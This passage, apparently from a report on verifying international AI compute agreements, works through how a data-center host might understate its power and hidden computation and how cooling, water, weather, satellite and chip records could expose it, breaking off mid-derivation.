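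This check assumes that the verifier can trust the flow meter and thermometers. If the host controls them, it can multiply the reported flow by 0.6 along with the power. The analyst then calculates 60 MW from 1,430 kg/s and a 10 K rise, and finds no residual. The host could instead leave the flow unchanged and lower the reported return temperature until the rise is 6 K. Either change takes one line of code, but it is harder to make the other records that depend on flow and temperature match.

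### Pump and fan power

A pump's flow rises in proportion to its speed, and its pressure rises with the square of its speed. Power is flow times pressure, so it rises with the cube. A pump at 60% speed therefore moves 60% as much water as at full speed and uses about 22% as much electricity. The same rule applies to fans.

Suppose the pumps at the example facility draw 1.5 MW at the true flow. At 60% of that flow, they would draw about 0.32 MW, because pump power varies with the cube of flow. A host that multiplies every column by 0.6 would report 0.9 MW, nearly three times the expected power. Even a 10% cut in flow should cut pump power by 27%, so a host that cuts both by 10% reports 23% more pump power than the rule predicts. An ordinary electricity meter can easily resolve a difference of that size, even where the flow meter can't.

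The cube rule is only approximate in a real plant. Many sites keep a minimum pressure in the pipes so that water reaches the farthest rack, which makes power fall more slowly than the rule predicts. Motors are also less efficient at low speed. The verifier should measure the actual relation between flow and power on the baseline visit. It also needs the speed and on/off state of each machine, because an operator with ten pumps can turn off four and cut both flow and power by roughly 40%. Without those records, a host could claim to have turned pumps off to explain pump power data that was scaled incorrectly.

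A host that lowers the recorded temperature rise instead of the recorded flow can leave the pump records unchanged. But its cooling-tower fans must still remove 100 MW in that day's weather, so it has to lower the fan records too, again by a different factor. It also runs a greater risk of being caught in an inspection. Under the large lie, the return pipe is 4 K warmer than the record, which a decent thermometer strapped to the pipe can detect, while the 1 K difference under the small lie takes more careful work to detect.

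### The delay between power and temperature

Water takes time to travel from the servers to the thermometer on the return pipe, so the reported temperature should follow the reported power after a delay. The delay is the mass of water between the two points divided by the flow. If that mass is 360 tonnes, the delay is about 150 seconds at the true flow and about 250 seconds at 1,430 kg/s.

Scaling a column of telemetry doesn't change its timing. If a host multiplies its reported flow by 0.6, the temperature record still lags the power record by 150 seconds, which is the delay for the true flow of 2,390 kg/s. The verifier can therefore estimate the flow from this delay without using the flow meter. To find the delay, the analyst shifts the temperature record against the power record until the two match best, much as forensic examiners do with grid frequency. Mixing in the pipes turns a sudden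 jump in power into a gradual change in temperature, so one event gives only a rough estimate, and the analyst should average over many.

The small lie implies a delay of about 167 seconds instead of 150. This 17-second difference may be measurable with accurate clocks and readings every ten seconds, but an uncorrected clock error of half a minute would hide it.

The method needs changes in load that last for minutes. Vercellino and colleagues recorded a ramp-up of about three minutes at the start of jobs that further trained a language model on 2 to 16 servers, and a similar ramp across a whole hall would show clearly in the water. Load changes within each one-second training iteration would not, because the water averages them out. If a host holds its load perfectly steady, the analyst has no change to time.

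A forger who lowers the flow must also recompute the temperature series with a longer delay to pass this test, which amounts to simulating the loop. Standard software may not simulate that delay. The cooling path that Ko and colleagues added to EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator, assumes that the energy balance settles immediately in each time step. Server coolant temperatures taken straight from it would therefore rise at the same moment as the chips draw power.

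### PUE and the weather

Wet-bulb temperature is the weather measure that matters most for evaporative towers. It is the lowest temperature water can reach by evaporating into the surrounding air, and it is measured by blowing air past a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth. Dry air takes up more vapor, so a 35 °C afternoon has a wet-bulb temperature of about 22 °C at 30% humidity but about 32 °C at 80%.

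A cooling tower can cool water only to within a few degrees of the wet-bulb temperature. On cool or dry days, the towers can do all the cooling with their fans running slowly. As the wet-bulb temperature rises, the fans speed up, and beyond some point the site has to start its chillers, refrigeration machines that use much more electricity than the fans. Hourly PUE plotted against wet-bulb temperature therefore tends to stay flat and then climb.

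The verifier can calculate wet-bulb temperatures from public weather records. If the example facility's PUE is 1.15 at a wet-bulb temperature of 10 °C and 1.25 at 25 °C, a host that invents a record with a constant PUE of 1.20 will report too much overhead on cool nights and too little on humid afternoons. At 60 MW of IT power, the error is 3 MW in each case. If the host instead copies cool March readings into a humid July week, the reported overhead will be about 6 MW too low.

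Scaling is harder to detect this way, because multiplying IT power and overhead by the same factor leaves PUE unchanged. But a site that really ran at 60 MW would have spare cooling-tower capacity, so its water would come closer to the wet-bulb temperature. Suppose the towers deliver water 5 K above the wet-bulb temperature at full load and 3 K above it at 60% load, and the chillers start when that water reaches 24 °C. The chillers would then start at a wet-bulb temperature of 19 °C at full load and 21 °C at 60% load. A scaled record would show them starting at 19 °C, 2 °C lower than the reported power implies. For the smaller understatement, the gap would be about half a degree, too small to distinguish from the difference between the weather at the site and at the nearest station.

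To pass the check, a host that knows its own curve would have to recompute the overhead for every hour, move the chillers' start times and rewrite each chiller's power records.

The verifier needs the curve for this site because PUE varies so much between sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating data-center capacity cites an average of 1.09 for Google's sites in 2025 and 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more in an industry survey. If the host leaves the grid intake unchanged, the small lie gives a PUE of 1.33, which falls between those averages. In simulations by Ko and colleagues, switching from air cooling to warm-water cooling lowered annual PUE from 1.43 to 1.25. Warm-water systems can run at 45 °C, and outdoor air can cool water that hot in almost any climate. Overhead at such a site should therefore depend less on the weather, which would weaken the weather test, and it should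 depend on ordinary air temperature instead of wet-bulb temperature.

### Estimating capacity from the cooling units

The cooling equipment itself is usually outdoors, so a verifier can count it in a satellite image without any records from the host. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts the capacity of a unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. It then uses two formulas:

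IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the units also remove from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence.

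The best published match is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across, and the model estimates a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by standard industry conversions. Those conversions use the same heat equation and assume the water cools by about 5.6 K. If it cooled by more, the same flow would remove more heat. This is one reason Epoch AI warns that true capacity could be as much as twice or half the model's figure, although it hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

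Omaha is one of two cases in which Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity, and the model was nearly exact in both. Where Epoch AI had another reference, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the reference data after initially finding larger errors. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of the model's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

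For the example facility, a factor of 1.4 means that the estimate would fall between about 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five. The large lie of 60 MW is outside that range, and the small lie of 90 MW is well inside it. If the verifier flags any site whose estimate is more than 1.4 times its reported IT power, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the test would flag about 10% of honest hosts, 75% of large lies and 19% of small lies. These rates are far too poor for the test to support a finding on its own. They also assume that every host installs exactly as much cooling as it uses, which is unrealistic.

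Cooling capacity can exceed what a site uses, because operators install spare units, size the plant for the hottest day of the year, and often build cooling before the chips arrive. A site with 100 MW of cooling may honestly run at 60 MW. Counting cooling units can expose a host that reports more power than its equipment could cool, but a host hiding computing would report less. Epoch AI treats newly installed cooling as a sign of how much IT power a site uses today, with wide error bars. That is reasonable for a company with no reason to buy cooling it won't use, but a host accused of understating its load can always say the extra units are for later. This excuse gets weaker with time, and a verifier with images from several years can ask why a supposedly idle row of chillers has needed replacing.

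The type of cooling equipment matters even more than the count. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, not cooling towers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to tell the types apart. Cooling towers stand in clusters and have large round fan openings. Air-cooled chillers look like boxes with a grid of smaller fans, which are usually visible only in images sharper than 30 cm per pixel. Water-cooled chillers are mostly indoors, so satellite images rarely show them. Epoch AI says its model doesn't cover standard Amazon data centers because they have no obvious outside fans.

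A host that plans ahead could exploit these gaps by putting its cooling indoors or by splitting the undeclared load into small pieces. Koopmanschap and Barten note that cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, and that 1 MW sites use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. Ten such plants on ordinary buildings could cool the 10 MW in the small lie, but the host would also have to spread out the chips.

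The Federation's report also discusses an objection from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. Its author concedes that the images can't show indoor hardware, but defends them as an independent check on construction and a rough guide to capacity. Both points seem right, but checking a site's telemetry requires evidence of power consumption, and Heim and Pilz's objection is strongest there.

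Spinning fans are some evidence that a building is in use. A satellite records the colors of an image at slightly different moments, so a moving fan blade leaves colored smears. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* page treats such smears on many fans, along with cars at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operating. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* page reaches the same conclusion about one building from its tower fans. But spinning fans are weak evidence of a building's load. Because of the cube rule, running all the fans slowly takes less power than running a few fast, so an efficient operator may keep every fan turning at 60% load.

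### Thermal images

A thermal camera could in principle detect heat that the host doesn't report. But it measures surface temperature, and most of the heat from an evaporative tower leaves in water vapor without warming any surface much.

The effect on the wider neighborhood is probably too small to use as a check. *Data centers are so hot their 'heat island' effect is raising temperatures* (Rogelberg, 2026) covered a study that claimed warming up to 6 miles from data centers. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) reports that the study put the average warming at about 2 °C and the maximum at 9 °C, but that, according to a newer study, such warming would take 6 to 43 times more heat than the sites can release. Simple arithmetic supports the newer study. If the example facility spread its 120 MW evenly over a circle with a 10 km radius,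 each square meter would get about 0.4 watts, compared with roughly 200 watts of sunshine averaged over day and night.

The newer study followed 12 data centers near Tokyo through 13 years of thermal satellite images and compared them with control sites. After a data center opened, the ground there was 1.8 to 2.2 °C cooler by day, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to see, the change directly over the buildings was negligible, and clusters several kilometers across warmed by less than 0.3 °C. Harper reports that in drier and more continental climates, night warming appeared during construction, before any servers were running. If a working data center is this hard to distinguish from a warehouse, these images can't distinguish a 60 MW load from a 100 MW load.

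Friedland (2025) found that an Atlanta data center was visibly hotter than the structures around it in thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite, but gave no temperature. A large roof can be hotter than its surroundings for reasons unrelated to servers, so an analyst would need images from before the site opened for comparison.

Sharper thermal cameras can show individual machines. In December 2025, the thermal-imaging company SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 m. SatVu, which sells such images, says the heat on chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant. It published no temperatures or megawatts. The image was already old when released. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the company's first satellite took it before the satellite's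 camera failed, and eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* dates that satellite's working life to June through December 2023.

The successor, HotSat-2, has the same resolution and works by day and night. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) points out that it detects only mid-wave infrared, and that measuring the absolute temperature of the sea surface requires two longer-wave channels, which current satellites carry only at much coarser resolution. This matters if a host discharges its heat into a river or the sea. Coarse-resolution satellites have tracked the warm plume from a Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW as far as 100 km, but the example facility would release roughly a hundredth of that plant's heat.

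At this resolution, a thermal image could contradict a host that blames an empty hall for its low power. Suppose the example facility has five equal halls and the host tells the large lie by reporting two of them as dark. If the chillers and transformers of those two halls are as warm as those of the other three on several nights, the host would have to explain the heat. It can avoid this by reporting all five halls at 60% instead. The verifier would then have to distinguish a chiller at 60% load from one at full load by surface temperature, and nobody has yet published data showing that a satellite can do this. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to work out when a site has started operating. A drone flying close to the units might do better than a satellite, provided that the host allows the flight and doesn't choose the day.

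## Checking reported cooling against water use

The heat balance relies on flow meters and thermometers that the host usually controls. At a site with evaporative cooling towers, removing that heat evaporates water, which the site has to replace. Most data centers buy this water from a public utility, which keeps its own meter readings and bills. If the host reports 60 MW but its towers evaporate enough water to remove 100 MW of heat, the utility's records are inconsistent with the report.

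### How a cooling tower uses water

Warm water from the building falls through a cooling tower in droplets or thin films while fans pull outdoor air past it. Some of the water evaporates, taking energy, called latent heat, from the remaining water and cooling it. At around 30 °C, the latent heat is about 2.43 MJ per kilogram. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.48 liters of water.

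The tower also sheds some heat by warming the air, which uses no water. *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from the heating and cooling engineering society ASHRAE, gives the rule of thumb that, under typical design conditions, a tower evaporates about 1% of its circulating water for every 12.5 °F (6.9 °C) of cooling. Cooling a kilogram of water by 6.9 °C removes 29 kJ, and evaporating 1% of it (10 grams) accounts for 24 kJ of that, or about 84%. A trade article, *Chiller Plant Efficiency Series* (2026), puts the evaporative share at 85–90%.

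Evaporation removes a smaller share of the heat in cool weather, when the air can take up more heat by warming. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) finds this effect in a model of liquid-cooled data centers, along with higher water use in arid regions. Humidity also affects the share, even at the same wet-bulb temperature. For example, if the wet-bulb temperature is 20 °C and the air leaves the tower saturated at 30 °C, evaporation removes about 76% of the heat load when the outdoor air is a humid 22 °C. It removes about 106% when the outdoor air is a dry 35 °C, because the tower is also cooling the incoming air. On a damp 7 °C day, with air leaving at 18 °C, the share is about 63%.

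### The make-up water balance

Evaporating water leaves its dissolved salts behind. If they build up, they form scale and corrode the equipment, so the operator drains some of the salty water and replaces it with fresh. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10* gives the balance as:

make-up water = evaporation + drained water + drift

Drift is the fine mist that the fans carry away. If it amounts to 0.005% of the circulating water, the example facility loses about 10 m³ a day, which the analyst can ignore. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's *Cooling Towers* (2012) adds a term for leaks and overflows, which should be zero at a well-run site.

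Cycles of concentration, or C, is the salt concentration of the drained water divided by that of the supply. When the salt level in the tower is steady, as much salt leaves as enters, so make-up water is C times drained water. Evaporation is the rest of the make-up water, which gives:

make-up water = evaporation × C / (C − 1)

At five cycles of concentration, a site drains a fifth of its make-up water. The Department of Energy says that many systems run at two to four cycles and that six or more may be possible. *An Enterprise Control Methodology for the Techno-Economic Assessment* (2019) gives a range of 2 to 10 for North American systems. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), Han, Li and colleagues estimate that U.S. data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, which corresponds to four cycles.

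### One day at the example facility

The example facility's IT equipment produces 2.4 million kWh of heat a day. If all of it reaches the towers, 80% leaves by evaporation, and the towers run at five cycles of concentration, they evaporate about 2,840 m³ of water a day and drain about 710 m³. The site therefore needs about 3,560 m³ of make-up water a day. ASHRAE's rule of thumb, applied to the site's circulating flow, gives an evaporation figure within 5% of the 2,840 m³ calculated here.

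The table shows the make-up water that each level of IT power would need under other assumptions.

| Heat leaving by evaporation | Cycles | 100 MW (truth) | 90 MW (small lie) | 60 MW (large lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 | 2,890 m³ | 2,600 m³ | 1,730 m³ |
| 80% | 10 | 3,160 m³ | 2,840 m³ | 1,900 m³ |
| 80% | 5 | 3,560 m³ | 3,200 m³ | 2,130 m³ |
| 80% | 3 | 4,270 m³ | 3,840 m³ | 2,560 m³ |
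| 100% | 5 | 4,440 m³ | 4,000 m³ | 2,670 m³ |
| 100% | 3 | 5,330 m³ | 4,800 m³ | 3,200 m³ |

If the utility's meter shows 3,560 m³, a reported 60 MW is inconsistent with it under any of these assumptions. A host reporting 90 MW could easily explain the reading by claiming an evaporative share of 89% instead of 80%, or 3.6 cycles of concentration instead of five.

The host could also argue that other equipment heats the water. According to ASHRAE, the traditional allowance for a chiller's compressor adds 25% to the heat the tower has to reject, though newer machines add much less. But the heat can't exceed the site's total reported power. Even if all 72 MW reported in the large lie reached the towers, they would need only 2,560 m³ of water at 80% and five cycles. With the 108 MW reported in the small lie, they would need up to 3,840 m³, which is more than the site used.

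A verifier with a good model of the towers can narrow the range. Suppose its threshold wrongly flags 1% of honest hosts. Under the small lie, water use is 11% above the prediction for the reported 90 MW. The test catches this lie about 46% of the time if the verifier can predict make-up water with a standard error of 5%, and 11% of the time if the standard error is 10%. Under the large lie, water use is 67% above the prediction, and the test would almost always catch the lie with either standard error.

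The U.S. Geological Survey has run a similar check on power plants, which also reject waste heat through water. In *Withdrawal and consumption of water by thermoelectric power plants*, Diehl and Harris (2014) calculated the waste heat of 1,290 plants and estimated the physically plausible range of water use for each. Plants that reported plausible figures for both water withdrawn and water consumed generated less than half of the electricity in 2010. In the follow-up for 2015, which has the same title, the agency found unrealistic fuel efficiency at 271 of 1,061 non-nuclear plants. Many of these plants had burned fuel in months when they generated no net electricity, probably because they were on standby. The agency could usually identify bad data but not correct it. *Impact of thermoelectric power plant operations and water use reporting methods* (2025) still describes inconsistent reporting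 as an obstacle.

These power plants weren't hiding computing, and there is no sign that most of their bad figures were deliberate. Data centers new to reporting would probably report no more accurately, at least in the first years, so a verifier that treated every implausible water record as evidence of a violation would accuse many honest hosts.

### The salt check

A host could reconcile 60 MW with 3,560 m³ by claiming that its towers ran at two cycles, with 83% of the heat leaving by evaporation. The towers would then have to drain 1,780 m³ a day instead of 710. An inspector can test this claim with a handheld conductivity meter, since dissolved salts make water conduct electricity. If the supply measures 400 microsiemens per centimeter and the tower water measures 2,000, the towers are running at five cycles.

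The measured cycles also give two separate estimates of evaporation:

- From the supply: evaporation = make-up water × (1 − 1/C)
- From the drain: evaporation = drained water × (C − 1)

If the host cuts the make-up record to 2,130 m³ but leaves the drain record at 710 m³, the ratio of the two flows is 3, while the conductivity ratio is 5. The Department of Energy tells operators that such a mismatch can mean leaks or "unauthorized draw-off". Cutting both records by 40% restores the flow ratio to 5. But if a sewer utility measured the 710 m³, an inspector could still use that figure and the conductivity ratio to calculate the true evaporation of 2,840 m³.

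The host could keep its real sewer flow down to the 430 m³ that its report implies by running the towers at nearly eight cycles, but the conductivity reading would show it. It could instead send about 280 m³ a day of salty water elsewhere, such as into a river or a hidden pipe.

The estimate from the supply is less sensitive to errors in C. At five cycles of concentration, a 5% error in C changes it by about 1%, compared with about 6% for the estimate from the drain.

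The salt concentration of the tower water also reflects recent operation, which the host can't change afterward. If the system holds 1,500 m³ and drains 710 m³ a day, its water turns over in about two days, so a surprise sample mostly reflects the previous few days. With a week's notice, the host could lower the reading by draining more water.

Water treatment can distort estimates of the cycles of concentration. Chlorine-based disinfectants add chloride, softening removes calcium and magnesium, and calcium can settle out as scale. The analyst should measure several substances and ask for the treatment log. If magnesium indicates five cycles and silica indicates eight, the towers may also be drawing on a source the host didn't report, because well water rarely has the same mix of minerals as the city supply.

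The host may also have reported its evaporation to the utility to lower its sewer bill. Many utilities base sewer charges on the water they supply, and the Department of Energy suggests asking for a credit for water that evaporates. If the host claimed a credit for 2,840 m³ a day, the utility has the true figure on file. To support the large lie, the host would have to give up the credit or persuade the utility to change its records.

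If the verifier has only the host's own water records, the host can pass these checks by multiplying all the flows by 0.6 and leaving the salt readings unchanged. A state that owns the utility can do the same to the utility's records.

### Water use per kilowatt-hour

The example facility evaporates about 1.18 liters per kilowatt-hour (L/kWh) of IT energy. Han and colleagues compiled 2024 figures, some of them estimates, for 12 operators and found that consumption ranged from 0.06 to 1.36 L/kWh. The average was 0.55 for the very large technology companies and 0.65 for companies that lease space to tenants. These averages cover whole fleets, which mix sites with cooling towers and sites that use almost no water.

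*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives ranges for each type of cooling, with PUE expressed relative to that of an evaporative tower.

| Cooling design | Water use (L/kWh) | Relative PUE |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative tower | 1.99–4.00 | 1.00 |
| Outside air, drawn in when the weather allows | 0.50–1.80 | 1.05–1.15 |
| Dry cooling with evaporative help | 0.30–1.50 | 1.10–1.20 |
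| Dry cooling only | About 0 | 1.25–1.40 |

Removing all of the IT heat by evaporation would take only 1.48 L/kWh, so the higher tower figures probably reflect drained water, heat from chillers and other equipment, or inefficient operation. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, separates a site's water inputs from its consumption, which is inputs minus whatever the site discharges. He also shows that differences in study design like those in the literature can change estimates of U.S. data-center water use about 24-fold. The verifier should therefore predict water use from measurements of the site's own towers, taken on the baseline visit, and use published averages only to spot gross errors.

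### Sites where the check fails

A dry cooler blows outdoor air over pipes of warm liquid and evaporates no water, so its water use can't be used to check its load. Dry coolers may become common for AI because they suit warm-water systems. Masanet estimates that with liquid at 45 °C, a dry cooler can work in outdoor air of up to about 40 °C.

The verifier needs to see a site's outdoor equipment, because terms such as "liquid cooled" and "closed loop" don't establish whether the site uses cooling towers. As *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) explains, "liquid cooled" describes how heat leaves the servers, and the building may still get rid of that heat through a tower. Han and colleagues describe a site under construction that recirculates its water in a closed loop but has secured 8 million gallons (about 30,000 m³) a day for evaporative cooling in peak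 heat.

A host could exploit this limit by sending 60 MW of heat to its towers and the hidden 40 MW to dry coolers. Its water bills would then be accurate and would match a report that leaves out the 40 MW. The host would need a second set of outdoor units, which satellite images might show, and probably more electricity for fans, which it would also have to hide.

Many sites use water only in hot weather. According to Han and colleagues, dry coolers with evaporative help typically use water for 5–15% of the year, and up to 40% in hot climates. One planned site in Wisconsin is expected to need it for at most 480 hours a year. At such sites, the check works only while water is in use, and the analyst has to know the temperature at which the water turns on. Hybrid towers are harder to check because the operator can choose how much heat leaves without evaporation, and can therefore explain almost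 any amount of water use by its choice of mode.

Even in ordinary cooling towers, water use varies with the season. Han and colleagues cite a Phoenix data center with a nearly constant load whose water use per kilowatt-hour in the peak month was 1.46 times its average. A July water bill should therefore be compared with the use expected in July weather, not with the annual average.

Other water sources can hide the extra use. Under the large lie, the host has to conceal 1,430 m³ a day:

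- Reclaimed wastewater often comes through a separate meter, perhaps from a different agency, so the drinking-water bill misses it. It also tends to be saltier, which lowers the cycles the towers can run at.
- A storage pond of 20,000 m³ could cover the gap for two weeks. It can defeat a daily or weekly comparison, but over a year the gap adds up to about 520,000 m³, and the pond has to be refilled from somewhere.
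- A private well would need to supply about 17 liters a second, which one good well can do. Wells are rare at data centers today. Bluefield Research, a consultancy, says about 97% of them rely on municipal water.

### Water records in real cases

No public case seems to exist in which water records proved a data center's power figures false. Some cases show how much a verifier might learn from such records.

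Google's site at The Dalles, Oregon, uses cooling towers. Bluefield Research reports that the site used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's supply, a figure disclosed as a result of a lawsuit. That is about 3,680 m³ a day, which would correspond to about 104 MW of heat under the example facility's assumptions and roughly 70 to 140 MW across the table's range. If the figure is consumption and excludes drained water, the central estimate rises to about 129 MW. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closest without Google's power records, but a claim of 30 MW would have been inconsistent with the water use.

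Citing water utility records, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's data centers in West Des Moines, Iowa, took in about 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, the month before OpenAI says it finished training its language model GPT-4. The records fit the timing of the training run, but they don't establish the load. If all of that water evaporated, it removed about 29 GWh of heat, an average of 40 MW over the month. The real load could have been much higher, because Microsoft said it draws water only when the temperature exceeds 29.3 °C, and the site used outside air in cooler hours.

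A case in Fayette County, Georgia, shows the opposite error. Skibell (2026), in *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water*, reports that a QTS data-center campus used more than 29 million gallons, probably over about four months, before the county billed for it. A 2025 letter from the county water system described two industrial connections, one installed without the water system's knowledge and the other not linked to the company's account. The water system's director later said her staff may have known about the connections. In Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026), officials blamed a change of metering systems that left some meters out of the new billing records.

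An analyst who assumed the site used evaporative cooling towers would estimate about 26 MW of load from this water use. But QTS said that the water went to construction work such as concrete and dust control, and that its closed-loop cooling consumes no water. If so, none of the water use reflected load. A verifier would have had no bill for several months, and would have needed to inspect the cooling equipment before drawing any conclusion from the bill.

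## Checking declared chips and computation against metered energy

Heat and water records help an analyst judge whether a site's reported power is accurate. But AI agreements would limit computing, so the analyst also has to check whether the declared chips could have drawn that power and whether the declared computation could have used that much energy.

### Power accounting by chip count

Epoch AI estimates a site's peak IT power from its chips:

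IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip is the chip's own power plus its share of the power used by the server's processors, memory and networking. IT overhead is the ratio of all IT power to AI server power. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and the reference design for one type of rack.

Suppose the example facility runs on NVIDIA's current Rubin GPUs, which come in racks of 72. NVIDIA rates a rack at 227 kW on its highest power setting, or 3.15 kW per GPU. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 3.59 kW of IT power per GPU.

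| | Truth | Small lie | Large lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported IT power | 100 MW | 90 MW | 60 MW |
| GPUs that would draw it at full rating | 27,800 | 25,000 | 16,700 |
| Racks | 386 | 348 | 232 |
| Hidden GPUs | none | 2,800 | 11,100 |
| Time for the hidden GPUs to perform 10²⁶ operations | – | 48 days | 12 days |

The last row assumes that the GPUs train a model with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. NVIDIA gives the peak as 17.5 quadrillion operations a second. A U.S. executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

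NVIDIA cautions that the power rating is a planning figure and does not predict what a workload will draw. Chips can run far below it, but they can't run above it for long. Suppose a host declares 16,700 GPUs and a trusted meter shows 100 MW of IT power. The declared chips can sustain only 60 MW, so the host has to explain the other 40 MW. It could avoid the question only by listing the other 155 racks in its inventory. If inspectors instead count all 27,800 GPUs and the host reports 60 MW, the shortfall could have several innocent explanations.

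**Idle chips.** Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100, an older NVIDIA chip rated at 400 W, drawing between 63 and 96 W. If idle Rubin servers also draw about a fifth of their full power, half the GPUs would have to be idle to explain the large lie, and one in eight to explain the small lie. An idle share of one in eight would not be surprising, but a host telling the large lie would be claiming to have left about $1.3 billion of hardware unused, based on Epoch AI's figure of about $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power for servers and networking.

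**Power caps.** Operators can limit a chip's power to get more computation per watt. According to the trade site Hashrate Index, a Rubin rack draws about 190 kW on its efficient setting and 230 kW at full power. With every rack on the efficient setting, the example facility would honestly report about 83 MW while all its GPUs were busy, so a cap can easily explain the small lie. Caps also make it unreliable to calculate the number of chips from power. NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW site that manages its power this way, while the calculation from the rating gives 27,800. NVIDIA's software also moves power between racks as demand changes, so the analyst needs a log of each rack's limit over time.

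A host could report its power use truthfully but list new chips as old ones. By the earlier rule of thumb, 10 MW runs roughly 10,000 H100s. The same power runs about 2,800 Rubins, which together have about 2.5 times the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If the host declared those Rubins as 10,000 H100s, the declared chips would match the metered energy, but the host would have concealed more than half of its computing capacity. An inspector could expose this by looking at the racks or checking serial numbers.

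The overhead figure is also uncertain. If the true ratio were between 1.10 and 1.20, the 27,800 GPUs would draw between 96 and 105 MW at full rating. Estimates for real sites vary more. Epoch AI gathered six estimates of the total power of each building at Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that OpenAI uses. The estimates, some from company reports and others from models of the chips and cooling equipment, ranged from 139 to 190 MW. A verifier who counts the chips can therefore detect a large lie but is unlikely to detect a small one.

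### How much computation a joule buys

Even a perfect match between declared chips and metered power would not show how much computing the chips did. Baker and colleagues note that a chip's utilization, the share of its peak speed that it achieves, can range from below 1% to around 90%.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, tested how closely power follows computation in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. They varied the model, the number format and the batch size (how many pieces of text the GPU processes at once). Predicting power from utilization with one straight line per GPU gave an average error of around 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size cut the error to around 1%.

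So a verifier who knows those settings can infer computation from power quite well, at least when the host is honest. A verifier who doesn't know them can be badly wrong. The GPUs ran at less than 1.3% of their peak speed with a batch size of 1 and at 28–44% with a batch size of 128, but the smaller batch still drew about 60% as much power as the larger one. A host could therefore declare a batch size of 1 while running batches of 128.

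The physical reason is that chips use most of their computing energy when circuits switch between 0 and 1, and the amount of switching per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues write a chip's power as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

They measured the energy per operation by having an A100 multiply matrices over and over, and they identified four things that change it:

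- Number format. Operations on 32-bit numbers switch more circuitry than operations on 8-bit numbers. This changed the energy by a factor of 13.5.
- Data values. Multiplying zeros switches very little, while a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns flips every input bit at each step. The factor was 1.88.
- Location of the data. Fetching numbers from distant memory costs more than reusing nearby ones. The factor was only 1.04 in this test, but would probably be larger for work that uses memory heavily.
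- Voltage. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, which rises with the chip's clock speed. The platform did not let them set the clock, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 from the physics of such chips.

Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on 8-bit zeros to 19.5 picojoules on 32-bit numbers with the checkerboard pattern. One joule is therefore enough for anywhere from about 50 billion to 1.3 trillion operations. The host controls all four factors, and a power meter shows none of them.

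### Deriving the bound on hidden computation

Kimpson and colleagues then ask how much hidden computation could fit behind a given energy reading. Their answer is β, the largest number of hidden operations that the reading can't exclude, divided by the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period. The derivation needs these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the A100 |
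|---|---|---|
| T | Length of the period | Any |
| M | Operations the chip could perform in T at its peak speed in the declared format | 312 trillion per second × T |
| D | Declared operations | The host chooses |
| h | D/M, the declared share of capacity | The host chooses |
| X | Hidden operations | Unknown |
| r_max, r_min | Most and least energy that a declared operation could take | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
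| q | Least energy that a hidden operation adds | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔE₀ | Range of possible overhead energy | 41.2 W × T |
| γ | Peak speed in the hidden format divided by peak speed in the declared format | 2 |

The values are for a case in which the host declares work on 16-bit numbers, the verifier can confirm this format, and the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers.

The total energy is the sum of the energy used by the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead. Hidden work can only add energy, so the verifier raises an alarm only if the total exceeds the most an honest host could have used, which is r_max × D plus the highest possible overhead.

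A cheating host keeps below that limit by running the declared work as cheaply as possible, at r_min, and holding the overhead to its lowest value. This leaves (r_max − r_min) × D + ΔE₀ joules to spend without causing an alarm. Each hidden operation takes at least q joules, so:

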